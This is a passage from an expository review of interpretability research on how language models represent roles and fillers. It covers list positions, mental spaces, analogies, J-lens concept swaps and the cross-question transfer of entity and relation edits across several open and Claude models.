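The mix of mechanisms changes in longer lists. With 20 groups, Gemma-2-2B relied on position almost entirely for the first and last groups, but position accounted for only about 20% of its answers in the middle. Many of its other answers came from groups near the right position, which suggests that its information about position was imprecise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for some of the rest. The model mostly used the lexical mechanism when a question asked for the last item in a group, and used the reflexive mechanism when it asked for the first, as in "Who loves tea?" This type of transformer can't use later tokens when it computes a token's vector, so the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about the "tea" that follows.

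Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They also fitted a formula that adds the three mechanisms together, with a broad peak around the position and sharp peaks for the other two. Its predictions for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. A formula that used position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming every group in the list was equally likely. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) likewise reports that the positional account works well at the edges of a list but much less well in the middle.

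The mixture also depends on training. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text relied on position, while models also trained on images matched the content of the question to the content of the list.

Only the positional mechanism is independent of the fillers. The lexical mechanism depends on the name, and the reflexive mechanism requires the answer to be present. So an edit that changes "second pair" to "fourth pair" might work in a short list but fail in the middle of a long one, even though every item has the same role in both. If an edit doesn't transfer, that doesn't show that the roles were different, because the model may have been retrieving the same role in another way.

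### One switch for beliefs, paintings and the past?

Position in a list is a fairly simple kind of role. A prompt can also give one thing different attributes in different contexts, such as a cup that is blue in reality, green in a painting, and red according to Alice. "The colour of the cup according to Alice" is then a role, and red is its filler. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts mental spaces and argued that people set them all up by the same operation. Formal theories of meaning, by contrast, usually treat belief, time and fiction separately because they follow different logical rules.

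Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested which of these views better describes language models. A typical prompt contained "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green", with the two sentences in random order. Their intervention copies a small part of the vector from another run, the donor, into the run on this prompt:

h becomes h + P(h′ − h)

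Here h is the vector in the run being edited and h′ is the donor's vector. P keeps only the part of their difference that lies in a chosen subspace, spanned by a small set of directions. If the subspace contained every direction, this would be ordinary patching. Steele and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained the directions to maximize how often the exchange made the model give the colour from the other context. They then tested the subspace on new prompts.

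To measure transfer, they trained a subspace on one type of context, such as hypotheticals, and used it unchanged on others, such as beliefs or the past. Two comparisons put the results in proportion. The *random-subspace floor* is how often a random subspace of the same size changes the answer, which was 28–38% of the time. The *within-type ceiling* is how often a trained subspace succeeds on its own type of context. The transfer index places the cross-type result between them:

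transfer index = (cross-type rate − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, with a floor of 38%, a ceiling of 100% and a cross-type rate of 83%, the index is 0.45/0.62, or about 0.73. The results for three small open models were:

| Model | Within type | Across types | Transfer index (range over three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 100% | about 92% | 0.885 (0.882–0.889) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) |
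| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.711 (0.662–0.741) |

Steele and colleagues decided in advance that an index of at least 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. All three averages meet this threshold, but the ranges for Qwen and Falcon3 extend below it. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others in every model, but a subspace trained on the past also worked for the future, changing 81–90% of answers.

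The edit might have transferred a colour from the donor prompt instead of a context. To check, Steele and colleagues used a donor prompt in which the painting had a different colour than in the prompt being edited. The model switched to the painting's colour in its own prompt, and produced the donor's colour at most 13% of the time. This is good evidence that the edit changed which role the model read, although they report the check for paintings, not for every pair of contexts in the transfer test.

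An ordinary steering vector would not have revealed any of this. Steering with the difference between the average activations in the two contexts changed 48% of Qwen's answers, which is within the range of 16% to 58% for random vectors of the same length. A poor vector can therefore make a model appear to have no shared mechanism.

### How far the sharing goes

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, examined belief more closely in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They distinguished the place where the model stores a colour from the place where it selects which colour to report.

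Models seem to encode the cup's colour the same way in Anna's belief and in reality. Editing a subspace trained to change the colour that Anna believes the cup to be also changed the cup's real colour, with 87–95% of its full effect. We would expect this if models store a filler the same way whatever its role. However, in the one model tested, a classifier trained on the vectors at the colour words perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones. Those vectors also recorded the role, but in a part that the edit didn't use.

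The models select the context at the end of the question, where belief and reality have separate subspaces. Intervening on either subspace switched the answer to its context every time. When one subspace was used in place of the other, it recovered at most 28% of the effect, and close to zero in two of the three model families. The models also use these directions in normal operation. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief directions from an ordinary run of OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to 0%. Removing random directions made almost no difference.

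In the transfer test across beliefs, paintings and the past, every prompt offered reality and one alternative. A model could pass with a general signal for "use the alternative", even if it had no shared way of selecting a particular alternative. Another experiment in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* supports this concern. When a prompt described both what someone used to believe and what they believe now, the subspaces for selecting the past belief and the present belief didn't transfer to each other at all. The word "one" in the title therefore seems too strong. The evidence supports a shared code for colours and some shared mechanism for selecting an alternative to reality, with separate signals for at least some contexts.

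### Having a relation and applying it

A model can track pairs and contexts without taking a relation from one pair and applying it to another. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of transfer in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, using prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They dropped analogies that the model could complete without the first pair, and kept only those for which it could name both authors when asked directly, so missing facts did not cause the remaining errors. For each of three open models, they compared 500 analogies that the model completed correctly with 500 that it got wrong.

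They first blocked the last token from attending to earlier parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to "Persuasion" made little difference. Blocking attention to "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle-to-upper layers did the most damage, so these tokens seem to carry the information the model needs.

Lee and colleagues tested what the tokens encoded by patching their vectors into a new prompt for naming relations. The prompt gave examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "Persuasion is to" followed by the vector from "Jane Austen". Facts about the individual entities were readable up to the middle-to-upper layers whether or not the model had completed the analogy correctly, but the relation was readable much more often when it had. At the "1984" token, the relation remained readable into the upper layers, where the model's answer is determined.

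This method probably overstates how often the vector contains the relation. The new prompt supplies the title "Persuasion", so a vector that only identified Jane Austen might let the model infer "author of". The difference in rates between correct and incorrect analogies is more informative than either rate, because Lee and colleagues used the same method for both.

They then tried to repair each failed analogy by replacing its first pair with one from a correct analogy that had the same relation. If the model still failed, they patched the vector from the second entity, such as "Jane Austen", into the word "as", which links the two halves of the analogy.

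| Share of failures repaired | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| By patching, among the rest | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| In total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

Lee and colleagues interpret the first row as failures to extract the relation and the second as failures to apply it. On that reading, about a third of all failures were extraction failures, and roughly a fifth were application failures that patching could fix. Neither repair worked for the remaining 38–50%, so application failures could make up much more than a fifth of the total.

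Another reason to think that extraction and application are separate is that these models process text from left to right, so their activations up to the word "as" can't depend on what follows. When a first pair works with one book and fails with another, the activations for that pair are identical in the two cases, so the difference must arise later, when the model applies the relation to the new book. But this also means that the vector at "as" wasn't faulty, because the same vector worked with the other book. Perhaps some books need a stronger signal, and patching supplies it.

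The repair figures are somewhat generous because they cover only three relations and the patching results come from whichever combination of layers worked best. Patching in an unrelated vector would show how many answers become correct through disturbance alone.

Still, the results fit the prediction that a model can encode a relation without applying it. Lee and colleagues argue that people differ from models in this respect because they find it easy to apply a relation once they have extracted it. That contrast may depend on the task, since the students in Novick and Holyoak's study often had trouble adapting a solution even after matching the parts of two problems.

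The mental-spaces study provides cleaner evidence of a similar separation, but for fillers instead of relations. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. Intervening on one trained subspace always changed the reported colour but never the recipient. Intervening on another always changed the recipient, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where the subspace for the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. If state names work the same way, a model that outputs "California" after a swap may still use Texas to compute other answers.

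### Matching two stories

To recognize an analogy between stories, a model must match several roles at once. Lee and colleagues gave models a source story and two candidates, one with a similar structure and one with similar nouns, and asked which was analogous. To measure how well two stories lined up, they compared the vector for each token in one story with the vectors for all tokens in the other. Two tokens match if each is the other's closest counterpart. The alignment score is the number of matches divided by the number of tokens in the shorter story. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs".

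When a model chose correctly, the source story lined up better with the analogous story than with the distractor, especially in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the source story lined up better with the distractor in most layers, but slightly better with the analogous story in the middle layers. Some of the right structure may therefore have been present without determining the answer.

This resembles Gentner's account, in which people match the parts of two situations one to one. But it is only a correlation, because Lee and colleagues didn't test whether changing the alignment changes the answer. The score also counts any pair of tokens that match, whether or not they have the same role.

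### One role code or several?

The best evidence for a general role code comes from sentences in which one person does something to another. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of Smolensky's tensor-product formula to the activations of seven language models. When they replaced a model's activations with those the formula produced, its behaviour stayed largely the same. They could also edit a role directly. After OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they could make it behave as if the lawyer were the clever one.

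McCoy and colleagues' most important test was whether their formula worked for new combinations of word and role. They fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" never appeared as the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. The formula should have failed if the model had a separate, unrelated code for each combination. However, the researchers supplied the list of possible roles, and a formula with finer distinctions than the model makes could fit just as well. "Scientist" had also appeared in other roles, so the test did not show whether the formula works for new words.

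Classifiers seem to have more trouble identifying a person's role when the words for the people are new. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, trained classifiers to tell whether a person in a sentence was doing something or having it done to them. The classifiers were right about 98% of the time when they used the full vector at the end of the sentence and had seen the pair of people, such as doctor and nurse, in training. On a pair they had never seen, they were right only 59–64% of the time at the person's own token, where chance is 50%. At the end of the sentence they did worse than chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to the design of the test. The main experiment had only three pairs, which left two for training when one was held out, so a classifier may have learned about doctors and teachers rather than roles. A larger set of people might give a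 better result.

Dawlah and colleagues also looked for roles in the part of the vector that J-lens directions capture. There the classifiers were right only 57–59% of the time even for familiar pairs, no better than with a random subspace of the same size. This suggests that J-lens swaps, like the one from Texas to California, can replace a filler while leaving most of the information about its role in place. It also makes the J-lens look less promising as a way to read roles.

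I think these experiments fit several partial role codes better than a single code that works for any filler. It makes some sense that the codes would differ by position. At a word's own token, the vector mainly has to hold one filler, so adding a role label may be enough. At the full stop after a sentence, where McCoy and colleagues tested their formula, one vector may have to summarise who did what to whom, and simple addition would mix up the roles. An edit at "Dallas" and an edit at the end of the question could therefore transfer quite differently, even if both replace Texas with California.

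The roles in these experiments are also simpler than "the place whose capital is wanted". A word's position in a list, its grammatical role and the context it belongs to are marked in the prompt before the model reaches the question. But nothing in the words "the state containing Dallas" indicates whether the next step is to find a capital, a largest city or a governor. For roles like this, the codes found so far don't show whether the model marks Texas with a role at all, or keeps one plain representation of Texas and uses the question to determine what to do with it.

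## When does a swapped-in entity give the right answer across questions?

If a model keeps one plain representation of Texas and uses the question to determine what to do with it, the same swap should work for any question about the place. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran the most direct test of this idea in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They replaced one concept with another inside a model and then asked several different questions about it. Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far larger than most models in the studies described so far.

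### A direction for each word

The swaps use J-lens directions, one for each entry in the model's vocabulary. A small change to the residual stream at one layer and token alters the model's final-layer vectors at that token and at later ones. For small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes how much each number in the final vector responds to each number in the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues computed this matrix on 1,000 texts and took the average:

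J = average of ∂(final vector at this token or a later one) / ∂(vector at this layer and token)

To choose its next word, a model multiplies its final vector by another matrix, W, which gives a score for every vocabulary entry. The product WJ therefore has one row per entry, and the row for "spider" is the J-lens vector for "spider" at that layer.

The average matters because an activation's effect in any single text depends on how that text uses the concept. Over many texts, these specific effects largely cancel, leaving the activation's general tendency to make the model say the word, immediately or later on.

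To swap "spider" for "ant", the researchers find the amounts a and b of the two J-lens vectors that together come closest to the activation h, and then exchange them:

h = a·spider + b·ant + rest

becomes b·spider + a·ant + rest

The rest of the activation stays the same, so the edit adds (a − b)(ant − spider). If the model was representing "spider" only weakly, the swap therefore changes little.

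### Changing a step the model doesn't write down

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens finds it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped in "ant" for "spider" at every token, the answer became "6".

They repeated this with 50 questions that have an unstated middle step, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, gave the right answer for the replacement in 54% of cases, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

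As with the Dallas swap, the vector for "ant" might simply contain a little of the answer, "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the middle step (spider for ant) with swapping the answer (8 for 6) at different depths. If the middle-step swap worked by carrying the answer, both swaps should work at the same depth. But the middle-step swap took effect about 17% earlier (the median for Sonnet 4.5), so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number of legs.

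An arithmetic example in the paper's appendix makes it look even less likely that the swapped-in vector carries an answer with it. Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", for which the intermediate results are 21 and 42 and the answer is 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the vector for 63 carried an answer, or just made words associated with 63 more likely, both swaps should have had the same result. Instead, the model added 7 to 63 in the first case and doubled 63 before adding 7 in the second. Replacing the operation "doubled" with "tripled" also changed the answer, to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

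This is a single sum, chosen to demonstrate a method, but it is better evidence of a role than any of the capital-city swaps. A number's depth in the network may mark its role. When Opus 4.5 worked on the same sum, 21 became the J-lens's top reading about 71% of the way through the network, and 42 did so about eight percentage points later. A swap puts 63 wherever the old number was, so 63 would take its place in the sequence. This would resemble Hummel and Holyoak's model of analogy, which marks roles by when units are active.

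### Which part of the representation matters?

J-lens vectors account for only a small part of a model's activations, so other representations of the spider may matter just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a second kind of vector without the J-lens. For each unstated concept, such as China, they collected prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different questions about it. They averaged the activations over these prompts and subtracted the average for all the concepts.

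They then split this vector into two parts. The first was the best approximation they could build from 25 J-lens vectors, and it typically captured 10–15% of the vector's variance. The second was the remainder. They tried swaps with each part on 90 questions.

| What they swapped | Right answer for the new concept |
|---|---|
| The concepts' own J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the averaged vector | 61% |
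| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-lens amounts held at their original values | 6% |

The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that when the remainder worked, it was mostly because later layers used it to rebuild the concept in J-lens form. So the later steps of these questions depend mainly on the J-lens part, even though most of what distinguishes "China" in the activations lies outside it. The J-lens part also seems to transfer fairly well across questions, because the averaged vector came from prompts that asked different things about the concept.

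### The same swap under different questions

For their main test of transfer, Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that each require a different fact about the same concept, such as "The capital of France is", "Most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". They applied the same France-to-China swap to each prompt, at every token and across a band of middle layers. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

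The full test covered four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four question types and four concepts, which form 12 ordered pairs, such as France to China and China to France. This gave 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 trials. The swap produced the right answer in 76 of them. At double strength, which removes twice as much of the old concept and adds twice as much of the new one, it succeeded in 101.

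Success varied widely between categories. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words never worked. Swaps between months and between animals worked in 34 of 96 trials combined, with a higher success rate for months. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the right answer for the original concept, but the new concept's answer often moved up the ranking. This shift, like the gains at double strength, suggests that many failed swaps pushed in the right direction but not far enough.

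The France-to-China swap wasn't built for any particular question, and it worked at the same strength under nearly all of them. This is good evidence for a code that isn't tied to one role. In Smolensky's scheme, an edit built for the role "the place whose capital is wanted" loses strength when the model reads it through the role "the place whose language is wanted".

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B with a different kind of edit. They looked for groups of features that tend to be active together and treated each group as the model's representation of a concept. They then turned off one concept's group and turned up another's.

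| Category | Question | Right answer for the new concept |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | capital | 98% |
| | currency | 93% |
| | language | 96% |
| English words | translation into Spanish, French or German | 75% on average |
| Verbs | synonym | 61% |
| | past tense | 61% |
| | first letter | 57% |
| | antonym | 45% |
| | capitalised form | 18% |

For countries and translated words, Deng and colleagues kept only the features that a concept had in common across questions, and tested them in differently worded prompts. For verbs, they got better results with a separate group of features for each question, so the verb figures are weaker evidence about transfer between questions. The very high figures for countries also call for some caution, because most of the concept groups begin in the model's first layer. The residual stream there holds little beyond the word itself, so turning one group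 off and another on is partly like changing the word in the prompt.

### Why did countries work better than numbers?

Gurnee and colleagues found that they could predict which swaps would succeed by measuring workspace loading before any intervention. Workspace loading is the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the J-lens vector of the concept being replaced (how closely the two point in the same direction), averaged over the concept's tokens and the token where the model gives its answer. Countries had the highest loading and swapped most reliably, while number words had the lowest loading and swapped poorly.

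Part of this relationship is built into the edit. The swap adds (a − b) times the difference between the two concepts, so low loading generally means a weak edit. It would be more informative to know whether loading still predicts success when all the edits are equally large. Loading also differs between categories, and other differences between countries and number words could explain some of the gap.

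Loading may be low because the model handles small numbers without using J-lens directions, or because it represents them in a similar way to countries but in directions that don't match the vectors for words such as "four". Swaps of 21 and 42 worked in the arithmetic example, which suggests that numbers as such aren't the problem.

No J-lens vector fully matches a concept whose name is longer than one vocabulary entry. For "Tchaikovsky", for example, the J-lens has vectors only for pieces of the name. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a vector for each whole word by averaging activations from passages where the word was about to appear. Swapping the whole-word vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first pieces of the two names did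 not. A swap may therefore fail because the researcher's vector represents the concept poorly, even if a better vector would have worked in every question.

### When the concept is there but the task doesn't use it

A swap can also fail because the task doesn't rely on the representation the swap changes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short Spanish passages, followed by a task, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the task's question.

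| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give that language's word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | yes | yes |

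Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the direct questions in nearly every trial but had little effect on continuing the passage or detecting the odd sentence. Yet the J-lens found "Spanish" about equally often in all of these tasks, so the concept was available even in the tasks where the model didn't use it.

This counts against a general push toward French, because an edit that makes everything French more likely should also have brought French into the continuation. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the swap covered only the question's tokens and the model could still copy the language of the passage.

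In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues applied the swap at every token. The model read a passage with lines of a fixed width, and they replaced each number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The model's answer changed from 46 to 65 when they asked for the length of a line, and from F to S when they asked for the first letter of the number. But when the model only had to continue the passage, it kept breaking lines in the same place. This last result has a different weakness, because numbers were almost absent from the J-lens while the model was continuing the text, so there was hardly anything to swap.

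Both experiments suggest that an edit transfers only to tasks that use the representation it changes. "The language of this passage" is arguably the same role whether the model names the language or writes in it, so this is another way an edit can fail even when the role stays the same.

### Why a changed answer can overstate transfer

The France-to-China results could also occur if the edit made everything connected with China more likely. "Beijing" could then become the top answer when the question called for a city, and "Chinese" when it called for a language. Counting changed answers would make this look like transfer through a role.

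A stricter test compares the effect of the edit with the effect of naming the new entity in the prompt. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* on six open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

In one of their examples, the name of one piece of software, SLIB, gives way to another, JDeveloper. Oracle Corporation developed JDeveloper, and its programming language is Java. For each question, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the model favours the right kind of answer over the other kind:

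contrast for the developer question = log P(Oracle Corporation) − log P(Java)

contrast for the language question = log P(Java) − log P(Oracle Corporation)

They then measured how much each contrast changes when the prompt says JDeveloper instead of SLIB. Call these changes δ₁ for the developer question and δ₂ for the language question. They split them into two components:

relation-selective component = (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

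shared component = (δ₁ − δ₂) / 2

The selective component measures how far each question moves towards its own answer, and the shared component measures how far both questions move towards the same answer, regardless of which question it answers. A purely general push would have only a shared component.

The following example uses made-up numbers, measured in nats. An increase of one nat multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by about 2.7.

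| | δ₁ (developer) | δ₂ (language) | Selective | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt names JDeveloper | +5 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| An edit transferred from another question | +3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

When the prompt names JDeveloper, Oracle Corporation gains five nats relative to Java in the developer question, but only one in the language question. The transferred edit gives it three nats in both. That might well be enough to change the answer to the developer question to Oracle Corporation, which would count as a success in a tally of changed answers. But the edit would also make the model more likely to answer the language question incorrectly with Oracle Corporation.

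The edit is wrong by two nats on each question. Predicting no change would be wrong by five nats on one question and one nat on the other, an average of three. The edit therefore removes a third of the average error without reproducing any of the selective component.

### How much of the response transfers?

Chen and colleagues built each edit by replacing one name with another in a question about one relation and recording how the activations halfway through a model changed. They then added that change to the activations for a question about the other relation that still contained the old name. For example, they would add an edit built from "What programming language was used to write SLIB?" to "What is the name of SLIB's developer?". Their main set had 140 such target questions.

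The table gives the share of the error that the edit removed. A score of 100% would mean the edit had the same effect as changing the name in the prompt. A score of 0% would mean it predicted that effect no better than assuming no change, and a negative score would mean it did worse. Llama and Gemma normally receive a special token at the start of a text, but Qwen doesn't use one. Chen and colleagues left this token out at first and later restored it.

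| Model | Overall | Selective | Overall, with start token | Selective, with start token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45% | 9% | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49% | −11% | 57% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22% | −10% | 68% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 50% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 20% | 41% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14% | −7% | 65% | 49% |

In Llama-3.2-1B without the start token, the edit removed 49% of the overall error but increased the selective error by 11.4%. Error in the shared component fell from 2.72 to 1.05 nats, while error in the selective component rose from 0.92 to 1.02 nats. The edit had mostly reproduced a shift towards the same answer in both questions.

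The 11.4% figure is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 43% worse to 10% better, and on two other sets of entities the selective error fell by 21% and 0.4%. It is safer to conclude that the edits didn't reliably reproduce the selective component in any of the three small models without the start token. Prompt format also made a big difference in these models. In a chat format, the edits reduced Llama-3.2-1B's selective error by 41%.

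The edits worked better in some larger models, reducing the selective error by 34–37% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the two further sets of entities, again without a start token. Chen and colleagues note that an edit would also tend to help if it pushed every question slightly towards its own answer, regardless of the new name. They therefore tried edits recorded for a different pair of names, whose effects ranged from a 9% increase in the selective error to a 5% reduction. So most of the improvement in these two models depended on using the right entity.

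Some of the shared component appears even without editing. When the prompt itself named the new entity, the selective component made up only 9–38% of the variance in the models' responses on the main set. Replacing SLIB with JDeveloper makes Oracle Corporation more likely partly because the names go together, whatever the question is. A faithful edit should reproduce this effect, but a test of roles has to measure the smaller, selective component.

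### The same edit in two questions

Chen and colleagues took these edits from questions about a relation, so the edits might carry information about that relation as well as the entity. To test this, they also recorded edits from sentences that ask about no particular relation, "Tell me about X." and "What do you know about X?". They added the same edit to both the developer question and the language question, only at the tokens of the name. If the model's output then shifts towards the right answer for each question, the difference between the outputs must come from the questions.

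Neutral edits for the correct name reduced selective error in all six models, with average reductions ranging from 0.16 nats in Llama-3.2-1B to 1.69 nats in Qwen2.5-7B. Random changes of the same size and neutral edits for the wrong name reduced it by at most 0.22 nats. The correct-name edits outperformed both controls in every model, although the result for Llama-3.2-1B was no longer statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests in the study. These experiments used the start token where a model expects one, so they aren't directly comparable with the weakest results in the table.

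This is the study's best evidence for role reading. The edit supplies an entity, and the question determines which fact about that entity becomes likelier. In a separate comparison in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, edits from neutral sentences removed 39–45% of the overall error, nearly as much as the 42–51% removed by edits from questions about the other relation. This result again fits a plain representation of the entity better than one tied to a role.

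Transfer is still far from complete. When Chen and colleagues let the models write their own answers after an edit taken from a question about the other relation, only 5–23% of the answers matched what the model wrote when the prompt contained the new name. They also tried replacing the token-by-token changes with a single vector, but even the best of 90 ways to build one did worse in five of the six models. This matters for ordinary steering, which usually adds a single direction.

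The result also depends on how deep in the network the change is made. A change at the input reproduces the new prompt exactly, since it amounts to changing the name. Halfway through the network, the same method removed 46–70% of the error with the models' usual start tokens. By then, some effects of the old name have already spread to other tokens.

Poor knowledge might explain some of the weak results in small models. Without the start token, the median combined probability of the published answers was only about one in 40,000 in Llama-3.2-1B, and lower in the other two small models. This is partly because an answer can be phrased in many ways. But if a model has barely learned who developed JDeveloper, there is little relation-selective response for an edit to reproduce. The capitals and languages of well-known countries are much easier, especially for a model as large as Sonnet 4.5.

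### What the replacements had in common

None of these experiments tested whether a model can keep two fillers in their proper roles. Gurnee and colleagues swapped a concept at every token, so the new concept replaced the old one wherever it appeared. They note that a J-lens reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are connected, and that the model may well assign them roles the method can't detect. The earlier sentence about Texas and Illinois would be a better test.

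The replacements also always came from the same category as the original. In the 192 trials, all listed in the appendix, countries replaced countries and months replaced months, without exception. The same was true of the 50 two-step questions. Deng and colleagues swapped countries with countries and verbs with verbs. Chen and colleagues used only new entities that had published answers to both questions. Nobody tested a month in a question about capitals, or an empire in a question about states, so we can't tell from these studies whether a filler that fits a role badly needs a stronger edit.

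An edit can need more strength even when the swapped-in entity fits the question. Swaps between animals rarely worked at normal strength, although an animal fits naturally in a question about animals.

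## When does a relation carry over to new words, formats and domains?

The previous experiments replaced an entity and kept the question. Researchers can also keep the entity and replace the relation. If a model handles "opposite of" separately from the words the relation connects, an edit that turns "opposite of" into "similar in meaning to" should work for any word in any language.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which includes the Dallas experiment, also describes an edit like this on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the sentence 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese. In each language, they inhibited a cluster of antonym features and activated a cluster of synonym features found with an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the sentence. They set the synonym features to six times their natural activation,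 but about four times was enough for the edit to work.

Changing the language helps rule out the possibility that the edit simply inserted a specific answer. If the synonym features had contained the English word "little", the French sentence should have ended in English. The edit changed the relation but kept the prompt's language and the word the relation applied to. But the experiment tested only one word in three languages, using features the researchers picked by hand.

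### Two ways to find a relation in a model

Other studies look for relations in the attention heads. If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", a model will usually continue with the opposite of the next word. Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small set of heads is largely responsible for this behavior, and that summing their outputs gives a "function vector" that can be reused in other contexts. In an example from Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson's *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), a model given only "fast:" outputs "slow" when the antonym vector is added.

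Researchers choose the heads for a function vector by patching. They take an intact prompt, such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean →", and a broken one, such as "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean →", whose pairs no longer share a relation. They run the model on the broken prompt, replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measure how much more likely "Dirty" becomes. The heads that raise this probability most go into the function vector.

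This procedure selects heads for their effect on the answer, even if they represent "opposite of" differently when the examples look different. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (*Causality ≠ Invariance*, 2026) also selected heads for how consistently they represent a relation. They wrote 1,050 prompts covering seven relations (opposites, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals). Each relation came in three formats: pairs in English, pairs in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English.

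Each head's output on every prompt is compared with its output on every other prompt. A head scores high if its outputs are more similar for prompts that share a relation than for prompts that don't, regardless of format. A concept vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs.

The two methods choose almost entirely different heads. The table shows how many heads appear at the top of both rankings.

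| Heads taken from each ranking | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 28 | 6 | 39 | 13 |

The separation is less complete further down the rankings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two sets of top 100 heads have 28 in common, while two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would have about ten. Some heads in the smaller models seem to do a bit of both.

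For a single relation, the function vector from open-ended examples and the one from multiple-choice examples are almost at right angles. Concept vectors group mainly by relation, but this is partly because Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for grouping this way on the same three formats, so steering is a more independent test.

### What is the opposite of "salty"?

For the steering test, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix two relations. A prompt might pair some English words with their opposites and others with their French translations, then end with a new English word. Models tend to translate the new word. The researchers added an antonym vector to the residual stream at the last token to see whether the model would give the opposite instead.

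When the new word is "salty", Llama-3.1-70B starts to write the French "salé" with a probability of 49%, compared with only 2% for "sweet". For each format the vector came from, the table shows which outputs gained the most probability, in percentage points.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English pairs | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French pairs | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
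| English multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet". So the function vector from French pairs carries "opposite of" together with something like "answer in French". The one from multiple-choice questions makes the model start an answer such as "(b)". Function vectors from Spanish examples pushed the models towards French translations almost as strongly as those from French examples did, so the language signal isn't specific to French.

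The "salty" example is a single query, edited at the layer where each vector worked best. Across all the relations and models, the contrast is less clear but in the same direction. Function vectors have larger effects when the source and target formats match, but often lose their effect when the formats differ. Concept vectors have smaller effects that hold up better across formats.

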